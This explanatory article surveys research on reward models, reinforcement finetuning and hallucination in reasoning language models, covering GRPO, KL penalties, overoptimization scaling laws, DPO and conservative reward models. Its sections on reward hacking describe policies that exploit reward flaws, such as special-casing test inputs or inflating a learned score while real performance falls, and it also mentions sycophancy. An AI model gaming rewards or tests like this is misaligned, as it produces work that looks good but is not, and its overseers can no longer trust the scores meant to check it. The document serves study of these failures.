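# Reward-Model Overfitting and Hallucination in Language Models Finetuned for Extended Reasoning

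## What are reward models, reinforcement finetuning and hallucination?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. It generates text by repeatedly sampling a token from these probabilities and adding it to the text. Developers first train the network on a very large body of text, then usually on a smaller collection of good example responses. In a later stage called reinforcement finetuning, the model generates responses, each response receives a numerical score, and developers adjust the network to make higher-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call the model in training the *policy* and treat it as a probability distribution over responses. They write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$.

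Much of this training now aims at extended reasoning, where the policy writes hundreds or thousands of tokens of working before answering. It has made models far better at mathematics and programming. There is also evidence that it can make them hallucinate more, meaning that they state false or unsupported claims as fact. Whether and how the score contributes to this depends a good deal on where the score comes from.

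### One training step

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a well-documented case of reinforcement finetuning, the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero by the Chinese company DeepSeek. At each step, the policy wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per response (later doubled). For a mathematics problem, a program compared the final answer with the known one and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A separate reward covered formatting, such as putting the reasoning between the right tags. Neither reward depended on whether the reasoning was sound. The training software then used all 512 scored responses to update the network once. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

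DeepSeek turned scores into updates with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each response only with the other responses to the same prompt. If a group of $G$ responses earns rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the *advantage* of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose the prompt asks what year a minor treaty took effect, and the policy writes four responses. One gives the right year, two give wrong years, and the fourth is "I don't know". An answer-matching rule gives them rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.433, so the correct response has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx 1.73$ and each of the others $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. Training therefore discourages "I don't know" as strongly as it discourages each wrong year. If all four responses are right, or none is,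 every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the policy (*Rewarding the Unlikely*, 2025), apart from the KL term explained below.

The update raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers that of the rest. Standard GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in a response. Therefore, when a response with a false sentence ends in the right number, the update reinforces that sentence as much as the rest of the response.

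GRPO simplifies an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO as a way to make several updates from one batch of samples without changing the policy too much. PPO uses the ratio of an action's probability under the current policy to its probability under the slightly older policy that produced the sample. For a language model, the action is a token. Once the ratio leaves a band, say 0.8 to 1.2, in the direction the advantage favours, clipping ensures that moving it further doesn't increase the training objective. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, the method averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it. The second average is negative because the method without clipping did very badly on one task.

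GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but drops its *value model*. This is a second network, usually about as large as the policy, that predicts the remaining reward from a partial response. PPO needs that prediction as the baseline for its advantages. DeepSeek's researchers argue that the prediction is nearly impossible for long reasoning, because the policy may later revise or contradict what it has already written. In their own comparison on a set of mathematics problems, PPO at its usual setting did considerably worse than GRPO, but it came close once they tuned a single parameter.

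### Where the score comes from

A *reward model* is a network, usually a language model with a new output layer, that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Developers train it on comparisons: a person, or another AI system, sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. People are inconsistent when they hand out absolute scores, which is the reason *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives for asking them to compare. The Bradley–Terry model connects the comparisons to scores. It takes the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ to be

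$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores mean a 50% chance either way; a lead of 2 points means 88%. Training adjusts the network to minimize $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, averaged over the comparisons. A pair that the model ranks correctly by 2 points costs about 0.13, and a pair that it ranks the wrong way round by 2 points costs about 2.13. Only differences count, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing.

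*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, reports how well reward models predict human preferences. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. In cross-validation, reward models predicted the preferences of labelers they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of labelers whose data they had not seen 69.6% of the time. Labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the reward model was nearly as good as a second labeler at predicting a labeler's choice. But it predicts only which response people prefer, and they can prefer a false one.

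A *judge* is a language model prompted or trained to grade responses, often by comparing them with a reference answer. In practice, judges and reward models overlap. For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare pairs of responses four times each, in random order to cancel any bias towards the response shown first. It then trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 of the resulting pairs. People did not choose the preferred responses at that step, so the reward model that supplied the policy's reward had learned the preferences of a judge, including its blind spots.

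A *verifiable reward* is a score computed by a fixed rule, such as whether the final answer matches the known one or whether the program passes its tests. This avoids scoring with a neural network, whose errors the model being trained could exploit. However, it only works for tasks where someone already has the answer or the tests. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training data because their correctness is hard to determine automatically, and a short story has no correct answer to check against.

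Scores also differ in how much of the response they cover. An outcome reward gives the finished response one score. A *process reward model* scores each step of the reasoning, which gives the policy more information about where it went wrong. But it is also another learned network that makes errors, which is why DeepSeek chose not to use learned outcome or process rewards on its reasoning tasks.

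### KL divergence and the KL penalty

A reward model is trained on people's comparisons of the responses available at the time. Finetuning then changes what the policy writes. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes this as a problem of extrapolation, because the reward model has to score text less and less like its training data as the policy moves away from its starting point.

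KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the policy has moved. For a prompt $x$,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a copy of the policy from before reinforcement finetuning. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree. If only two responses were possible, and training moved the policy from 50/50 to 90/10, it would be about 0.37 in natural-log units. Nobody can sum over every possible response, so training software estimates the quantity from the sampled tokens, by taking the difference between each token's log-probability under the two models, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out.

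The *KL penalty* subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the reward, so that training maximizes the average of $r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}$. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI study that trained models to summarize Reddit posts with a learned reward, gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single style of response, and it keeps the policy near text that the reward model can score reliably. The second reason does not apply when a rule does the scoring. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training accordingly used a coefficient of only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the policy could drift further from the original model.

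Where the penalty is applied also matters for long responses. PPO implementations usually subtract it from the reward at each token, and DeepSeek's researchers suspect that this discourages length, since the total penalty grows as the response gets longer. GRPO instead includes it in the training objective as a separate term.

### Overfitting, overoptimization and reward hacking

Writers often use these terms interchangeably, which hides the fact that they concern different objects at different times.

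*Reward-model overfitting* occurs when a reward model fits accidental patterns in its comparison data, which makes its scores misleading on new responses. It can happen before any policy training begins. When the InstructGPT team shuffled all its comparison pairs into one dataset, a single pass was enough to make the reward model overfit, because each ranked response appeared in several pairs. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same update fixed the problem. Developers usually detect overfitting by testing the reward model on comparisons held back from training.

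A policy is *overoptimized* when further training still raises the *proxy reward*, the score that training optimizes, while the *gold reward*, a better measure of quality that researchers use as a check, falls. In the summarization study, human comparisons served as the gold measure; in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a separate reward model did. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes this from overfitting: an overfitted model does badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized policy has improved at the proxy, which was never quite the right target. A reward model can therefore pass every held-out test and still be overoptimized against, because those tests contain responses from the old policy. Overfitting makes overoptimization worse by adding errors for the policy to exploit, but it is only one of several sources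 of error. The summarization study confused the two terms early on with a caption that says optimizing against the reward model "eventually overfits".

*Reward hacking* is behaviour in which the policy scores well by exploiting a flaw in the reward, without doing what its designers wanted. It doesn't require a learned reward, since a program that special-cases the test inputs hacks a verifiable one. The term is used loosely, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists reward gaming, specification gaming and reward overoptimization among its near-synonyms. DeepSeek uses "reward hacking" for a run in which the helpfulness reward model's score kept rising while performance on competitive programming problems fell, which is also overoptimization as defined above.

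### Three kinds of hallucination

The simplest kind of hallucination is a **false fact**, such as a wrong birthplace or a citation to an article that does not exist. Checking it requires a source of truth outside the response. Some tests use a narrower standard and check only whether a text given to the model supports the statement. The InstructGPT labelers used this standard when they marked hallucinations in tasks such as summarization, where everything in the response should come from the input.

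An **unsupported reasoning step** occurs within the chain of reasoning, and the final answer may still be right. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) look for such steps by splitting the reasoning into sentences and having a language model compare each with evidence such as Wikipedia passages. A sentence scores 1 if the evidence entails it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 if it is neutral. The neutral class is needed because reasoning contains many remarks like "Wait" that assert nothing, but it would also include invented details that the evidence doesn't cover.

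The third kind is **an answer to an unanswerable question**. For example, if a train leaves at noon and travels 120 kilometres, its speed can't be determined without an arrival time, so "60 km/h" is a hallucination even if the arithmetic behind it is correct. The right response is *abstention*, declining to answer because information or knowledge is missing. (Some papers call this refusal, but others use that word only for declining harmful requests.) A related property is *calibration*, how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence.

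A reward that only checks whether the final answer matches a reference affects different kinds of hallucination very unevenly. It penalizes a false fact when that fact is the answer or makes the answer wrong, but it does not penalize a faulty reasoning step that leaves the answer correct. It also does not discourage the model from answering unanswerable questions unless the training set includes such questions with abstention as the correct answer.

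### Two bodies of evidence, two kinds of reward

The classic experiments on overoptimization used learned rewards and mostly short responses without extended reasoning. Much of the work on hallucination in reasoning models concerns training with verifiable rewards. Li and Ng report that hallucination rises after such training, and they analyse a reward of 1 or 0 for the final answer. Reward-model overfitting cannot explain the rise if the training used no reward model. Training with a learned reward also does not always increase hallucination. InstructGPT made up facts less often than GPT-3, the model it started from, on tasks with a source text, although that comparison also includes the effect of supervised training on human demonstrations.

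Wang and colleagues describe both literatures in the same terms. They argue that an answer-checking rule is also a proxy because it doesn't check how the answer was reached, and a policy can exploit that gap much as it exploits a reward model's errors. This seems right, but it doesn't establish that the two failures share a mechanism, and a curve measured with a reward model is little help in predicting what will happen with a rule.

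Many of the models in these studies are also hard to classify. Some learned to reason through *distillation*, which is supervised training on another model's written reasoning, and had no reinforcement finetuning for reasoning themselves. DeepSeek-R1, which appears in much of the hallucination research, was trained with a mixture of methods. Its reasoning tasks had rule-based rewards throughout. Between its two reinforcement stages, it had supervised training on about 800,000 examples, some of which a judge had filtered. The last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second reinforcement stage added learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. A change in how often R1 hallucinates could come from any of these parts of its training.

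## What happens when a model is optimized too hard against a learned reward?

A policy trained against a learned reward usually improves for a while before overoptimization sets in. Finding that point is expensive because each measurement along the way needs a new round of human comparisons. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided this cost by using a model in place of the human raters. Much of the later work followed the approach in their paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

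### The gold-and-proxy design

The researchers treated the scores from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. This gold model scored both responses in each of 100,000 pairs, and they always labeled the higher-scoring one as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized policies against a proxy alone and used the gold model only to grade the results, which they could do as often as they liked.

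The policies were GPT-3 models, most with 1.2 billion parameters, that had already been trained on human demonstrations. The team optimized against the proxy in two ways. The first was *best-of-n sampling*, which generates $n$ responses to a prompt and selects the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy. The second was reinforcement learning with PPO, which updates the policy. The team set the KL penalty to zero in nearly all of the PPO runs.

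KL divergence from the starting policy gave both methods a common scale. For best-of-n it depends only on $n$:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Choosing the best of 1,000 responses therefore produces a KL divergence of about 5.9 nats (natural-log units), and choosing the best of 60,000 produces about 10. The gold reward curves took their simplest form as functions of $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$. With both methods, the average gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing.

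One of the test prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With $n = 10$, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With $n = 100$, it picked a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With $n = 30{,}000$, it picked an answer about potholes, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Gold scores for single questions are this erratic, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

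### The two fitted curves

For best-of-n, the gold reward followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d),$$

and for reinforcement learning it followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

Both formulas set the starting policy's gold reward to zero. The positive coefficients $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy's size and training data, and the team fitted them separately for each method. Roughly, $a$ describes how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ describes how strongly the proxy's errors then lower it.

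The best-of-n peak occurs where the derivative $a - 2bd$ is zero, at $d = a/2b$, and its height is $a^2/4b$. (A caption in the paper gives $a/2b$ as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) With the invented coefficients $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, gold reward peaks at $d = 2.5$, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. The gain there is 1.25, and reaching it takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. The gain falls to 0.8 at $d = 4$ and to zero at $d = 5$. Reaching $d = 5$ would take about 200 billion samples per prompt, so with these coefficients nobody could lose the whole gain through best-of-n by accident.

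For reinforcement learning, the derivative is $a - b\log d - b$, which is zero at

$$d = e^{a/b - 1},$$

where the gain is $b\,e^{a/b-1}$. With another invented pair, $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the peak is at $d \approx 2.72$ with a gain of about 1.36, and the gain reaches zero at $d \approx 7.39$. Because $b$ sits in an exponent, a small error in estimating it moves the predicted peak a long way. Lowering $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to about 20. The same 20% cut in the best-of-n example only moves it from 6.25 to about 9.8.

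The best-of-n formula has better evidence. The team chose it after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement-learning formula also extrapolated well, but the team chose it after seeing all the data. That formula can't be right very near the start of training, because its slope there is infinite.

Reinforcement learning also uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach its peak. Lambert puts the difference at about tenfold in *Lecture 9* of his course on reinforcement learning from human feedback. Best-of-n only selects among responses that the starting policy writes, whereas each PPO update starts from the policy produced by the last one, so the changes accumulate. A KL budget that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for the other. When the team plotted gold score against proxy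 score instead, the two methods looked much more similar, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

### Why the gold reward falls

Part of the gap between proxy and gold rewards is selection bias, since the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

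Simple noise doesn't explain a decline, however. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise that averages zero, and both are normally distributed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton prove that a response's expected gold score then rises above average by a fixed share of its proxy score's rise, namely

$$\frac{\text{Var(gold)}}{\text{Var(gold)} + \text{Var(noise)}}.$$

If the gold reward and the proxy's error have equal variance, a response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy has an expected gold reward 1 point above average. Optimization therefore produces only half the gain that the proxy shows, but it does not lower the expected gold reward.

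The gold score falls only if the proxy's errors get worse in the direction that optimization takes. The 2022 paper uses length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the comparison data, the proxy may learn that longer is better without limit. The policy eventually writes answers longer than any in that data, and at those lengths the pattern no longer holds. The paper tentatively attributes most of the $b$ term to failures of this kind, and the gap between $a$ and the proxy's own slope to noise. This reading is plausible, but the experiments don't separate the two causes.

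Optimizing against an imperfect proxy does not always reduce true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. This proxy still ranks responses perfectly, so using it for best-of-n is harmless. Khalaf and colleagues list four ways true reward can change as optimization increases: steady improvement, improvement and then decline, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement.

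They also state a theorem that, under best-of-n and similar methods, the true reward changes direction at most once as optimization increases. This is too general as written. Suppose the only good responses are those between the 10th and 20th percentiles of proxy score and those between the 80th and 85th. The chance that best-of-n picks a good response is 15% with one sample, 10.9% with three, and 11.6% with five, and it falls again after that, so the true reward changes direction twice. The claim holds if true quality rises and then falls as the proxy score increases, which is how people usually picture overoptimization.

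### The same shape without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, so it might seem immune. It starts from a known result about the KL-penalized objective: the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

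where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Put this into the Bradley–Terry loss and $c(x)$ cancels, because only differences between scores count. What remains is a loss in the policy's own probabilities, which developers can minimize directly on the comparison data. The policy is in effect its own reward model. A smaller $\beta$ lets it move further from the reference model.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for overoptimization in this setting. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of $\beta$ for each method. The gold measure was the share of 256 held-out prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the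 one in the dataset.

With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, though IPO degraded least. Runs with a wide KL budget peaked after only a quarter of the first pass through the data, so repeated exposure to the same examples, the usual cause of overfitting, can't explain the decline.

The reinforcement-learning formula from 2022 fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The result is therefore good evidence that win rates rise and then fall, but only weak evidence for either formula. *RePO* (2025) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits another direct method when the average reward margin between preferred and rejected responses is used in place of $d$.

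The cause must be somewhat different here, because no separate reward model scores new text during training. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the comparisons cover a tiny fraction of all possible responses, which leaves the policy's behaviour on the rest largely unconstrained. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses, A, B and C, and the data might contain one comparison that favours A over B and one that favours B over A. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, any policy that also gives them equal probability minimizes DPO's loss. One such policy gives A and B 1% each and puts the other 98% on C, which appears in neither comparison. In a toy problem with a single comparison between two sequences of actions, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences outside that comparison.

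*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) applied the gold-and-proxy design to policies trained against judges. The gold model was a 32-billion-parameter judge finetuned to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes. It labeled comparisons for training smaller judges. A policy then wrote two new stories for each prompt, a small judge picked the better one, and DPO updated the policy. The policies' Elo ratings came from the gold judge's comparisons.

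In one run, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained against a judge of the same size that reasoned before each verdict. The policy's gold rating peaked at 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, below the 542 reached by a policy whose judge was the same base model without finetuning. Judges that gave verdicts without reasoning led to higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched settings, although the reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories. The team trained the two types of judge with different algorithms, so the reasoning itself may not explain the difference.

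### How much optimization a dataset can support

More comparisons should make a better proxy and allow more optimization before quality falls. In the 2022 experiments, proxies with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, and gold scores improved with more data beyond that. But the team found no clean formula for the improvement. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed that the achievable gain over the starting policy grows in proportion to

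$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget, the furthest that the policy may move from its starting point. Whichever of $\log M$ and $K$ is smaller limits the gain.

The proof uses a simplified model. Every possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of the responses admissible. The starting policy picks among the admissible responses without any information about their rewards. The proof bounds the gain in two separate ways.

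One limit comes from the KL budget. A policy that stays close to a blind choice can't do much better than a blind choice. For any $t > 0$, the gain is at most

$$\frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

This bound is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Its square-root growth matches the start of the 2022 best-of-n curve, where gold reward grows in proportion to $d$, the square root of the KL divergence.

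The amount of data sets the other limit. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, and they carry no information about any other response, so the expected reward of any other response is the average. A policy can do no better than the best admissible response among those compared, and on average at most $2pM$ of them are admissible. The expected maximum of $m$ normal draws grows only as $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$, and the limit is $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

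Both limits hold, so the smaller one applies. To show that a policy can get near it, the researchers construct a dataset that compares every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses. This uses roughly $M$ comparisons and gives a complete ranking, from which the policy picks the best admissible response that its KL budget allows. Covering only $\sqrt{2M}$ responses reduces the gain only slightly, because taking a square root inside a logarithm halves the logarithm. For large $M$ and $K$, the gain is therefore within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the upper limit. A version of the proof with noisy preferences gives the same rate of growth.

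In the experiment, a 70-billion-parameter reward model provided the gold reward. It labeled pairs of responses from one fixed model, and the researchers trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then used each proxy for best-of-$n$ sampling on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any $n$. They also reweighted the same 8,192 responses by $e^{\beta \hat r}$, where $\hat r$ is the proxy score, to approximate the policy that ideal KL-penalized training would produce.

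The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in peak gold reward that each formula explains. Every formula had two free constants. In the noisy runs, the labels were drawn at random with a bias toward the response with the higher gold score, and about a third disagreed with the gold ranking.

| Proxy size | Labels | Method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
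| 0.6B | Noiseless | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Noiseless | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ is clearly wrong, but the evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ is weaker. The two are indistinguishable with the smallest proxy, and the researchers' paired tests favour $\sqrt{\log M}$ only for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. The theory assumes that gold scores are normally distributed, but the fit held up even though the scores on the four prompts they inspected were not. They added data by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so the experiment doesn't establish the effect of more comparisons per prompt.

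The law implies that $K$ should grow with $\log M$. If a team has found a good KL budget for 10,000 comparisons and then collects 100,000, it should add about $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ nats to that budget. This figure is approximate because the upper limit and the matching construction differ by a factor of two in how fast $K$ should grow. The law also gives no starting value for $K$, because $p$ is an idealization that nobody can measure from a real dataset. The returns on data are small, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

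The law gives an upper bound on what any policy could gain from the data. This bound levels off once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, so it doesn't describe the fall in gold reward either. The proxy in the proof scores each response by its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Optimizing such a proxy never lowers expected gold reward, but this isn't guaranteed for a reward model trained on real comparisons.

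### What the gold score misses

In all of these experiments the gold measure is a model, and it can be wrong. In the riddle from 2022, it scored the pothole answer above "A sponge", giving its highest score to a wrong answer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton name this as the main limitation of their design, which measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model but not how far the gold model departs from what people want. If both models make the same mistake, the curve doesn't show it. Checking a policy with a separately trained reward model, a common way to detect overoptimization, has the same weakness.

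Two results in the story-writing study illustrate the problem. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated checkpoint began with the same line, and the gold judge still rated that checkpoint highly. Raychev and colleagues also asked a different judge to compare stories from policies trained with reasoning and non-reasoning judges. It preferred the stories from policies trained with non-reasoning judges in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split, although the gold judge had rated those policies clearly higher.

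Another limitation of the 2026 data law is that nobody trained a policy to test it. Best-of-n and reweighting only use responses that the starting model already produces reasonably often, whereas reinforcement finetuning can make a policy write text that the starting model would almost never write. Aouad and colleagues list policy training and human preferences as the next things to test.

None of these studies measured hallucination, and none trained a policy to reason at length. A falling gold score could mean that the policy is stating more falsehoods, or just that its responses have become too long or repetitive. Lambert lists the typical signs of overoptimization in early chat models as stock phrases, repetition, hedging, excessive apology and sycophancy, most of which don't involve false claims. In the story-writing study, the policy was supposed to make things up. Whether overoptimization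 makes a policy less truthful depends on which errors its reward model makes, especially whether the reward model scores confident false statements above honest uncertainty.

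## Why do reward models give high scores to false statements?

A reward model can check a claim only against what it learned in training. If a response names the birthplace of an obscure painter, a reward model with no information about that painter still has to return a score. That score depends partly on the labels of other unfamiliar statements in its training data. It also depends on style, because the people who compared the training responses often favoured confident, long or agreeable ones.

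### The default score for unfamiliar facts

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied how finetuned models behave on inputs that they know nothing about. They call an input unfamiliar if the pretrained model does badly on it before any finetuning. Their hypothesis is that finetuning can't easily teach a network the right output for each unfamiliar example, but the network can still reduce its error by learning a single output that fits all of them tolerably well. In symbols, this "blind guess" is

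$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_P \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the label of training example $i$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. $P$ doesn't depend on the input. For a reward model that predicts whether an answer is correct, the blind guess under the usual log loss is just the share of unfamiliar training examples with the label "correct". If that share is 80%, the model learns to give about 0.8 to anything it doesn't recognize, whether true or false.

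To test this, the team finetuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to score answers as correct (1) or incorrect (0). The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and TriviaQA, which contains short trivia questions. On TriviaQA, the team measured unfamiliarity by sampling 12 answers from the pretrained model and counting the wrong ones. On MMLU, it measured unfamiliarity by how little probability the pretrained model gave the correct choice.

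The team trained two reward models on each dataset. Both saw familiar questions with an even mix of correct and incorrect answers. For unfamiliar questions, one reward model saw only correct answers and the other saw only incorrect ones. On new questions, as unfamiliarity increased, the first model's scores drifted toward 1 and the second model's toward 0, for correct and incorrect answers alike. (Policies trained with rule-based rewards also fell back on a default, which was to guess or to abstain depending on what abstaining earned.)

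These training sets were deliberately extreme, and real ones mix true and false statements about unfamiliar subjects. Kang and colleagues also note that their account covers only entirely unfamiliar questions, but many real questions are partly familiar.

### The conservative reward model

A default that applies equally to true and false statements can't make a false statement outscore a true one, but it does harm because the policy could instead leave the claim out.

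In their experiments on longer responses, Kang and colleagues used a reward of +2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one. A claim with probability $p$ of being true therefore adds $2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3$ on average, which is positive only if $p$ exceeds 0.6. Suppose a policy's guesses about the plot of an obscure film are right 30% of the time. With accurate rewards, each guess lowers the total by 1.5 points on average, so training teaches the policy to omit such details. But if the reward model gives every unfamiliar detail an 80% chance of being true, each guess appears to add 1 point on average, and training teaches the policy to include more of them. Underestimates instead lead the policy to omit some true details. The team therefore expected overestimates to be more harmful than underestimates.

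A reward model can overestimate scores when a more knowledgeable model writes its training responses. For example, GPT-3.5's responses contain many true facts outside Llama 2 7B's knowledge. These facts have high labels, so a reward model built on Llama 2 7B and trained on them learns that unfamiliar details tend to deserve high scores. A *conservative reward model* is trained on responses written by the same pretrained model it is built on. Where that model lacks knowledge, its responses are mostly wrong and get low labels, so the reward model learns to give unfamiliar details low scores by default.

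The team compared the two kinds of reward model on one-sentence biographies and plot summaries. For each task, it trained a standard reward model on 10,000 responses from GPT-3.5 and a conservative one on 10,000 responses from a finetuned Llama 2 7B. The labels came from FActScore, an automated system that splits a response into single facts and checks each using retrieved text. The team then used PPO to train one policy against each reward model, starting both from the same supervised model. Only the standard reward model greatly overestimated the reward on unfamiliar subjects.

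In the 2024 preprint of the paper, Kang and colleagues give the average share of stated facts that were true:

| Task | Supervised training only | PPO with standard reward model | PPO with conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Plot summaries | 45% | 54% | 80% |

The two PPO policies stated about the same number of true facts, so the one trained with the conservative reward model did better by stating fewer false ones. When asked for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, the supervised model described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The policy trained with the conservative reward model wrote only that it is a series of short films featuring puppets.

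Even the standard reward model produced a more truthful policy than supervised training alone, so its overestimates reduced the benefit of finetuning but did not eliminate it. The default score may not explain the whole difference between the reward models. The conservative one was also trained on text much like the policy's own, which should make its scores more accurate regardless of its default score, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. FActScore supplied both the training labels and the final measurements, so the results would not reveal any errors it made consistently.

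### What a reward model learns from comparisons

Kang and colleagues trained their reward models on whether facts were true. Most reward models instead learn from comparisons, where a default score added to both responses cancels out. These models can still reward false statements, because when a model can't distinguish which of two unfamiliar responses is true, it can reduce its loss by relying on any visible feature that usually accompanies the preferred one. Style would then matter most where the model lacks knowledge. This is a plausible extension of the blind-guess account, but the MMLU and TriviaQA experiments don't test it.

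Some evidence suggests that reward models are worse at detecting naturally occurring errors than artificial ones. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes a test in which the reward model must pick out an accurate response from among false ones. Some of the false responses contain mistakes that language models made on their own, and others contain subtle errors that models were instructed to insert. Reward models did worst when all the false responses contained natural mistakes, which are also the kind that a policy produces during training.

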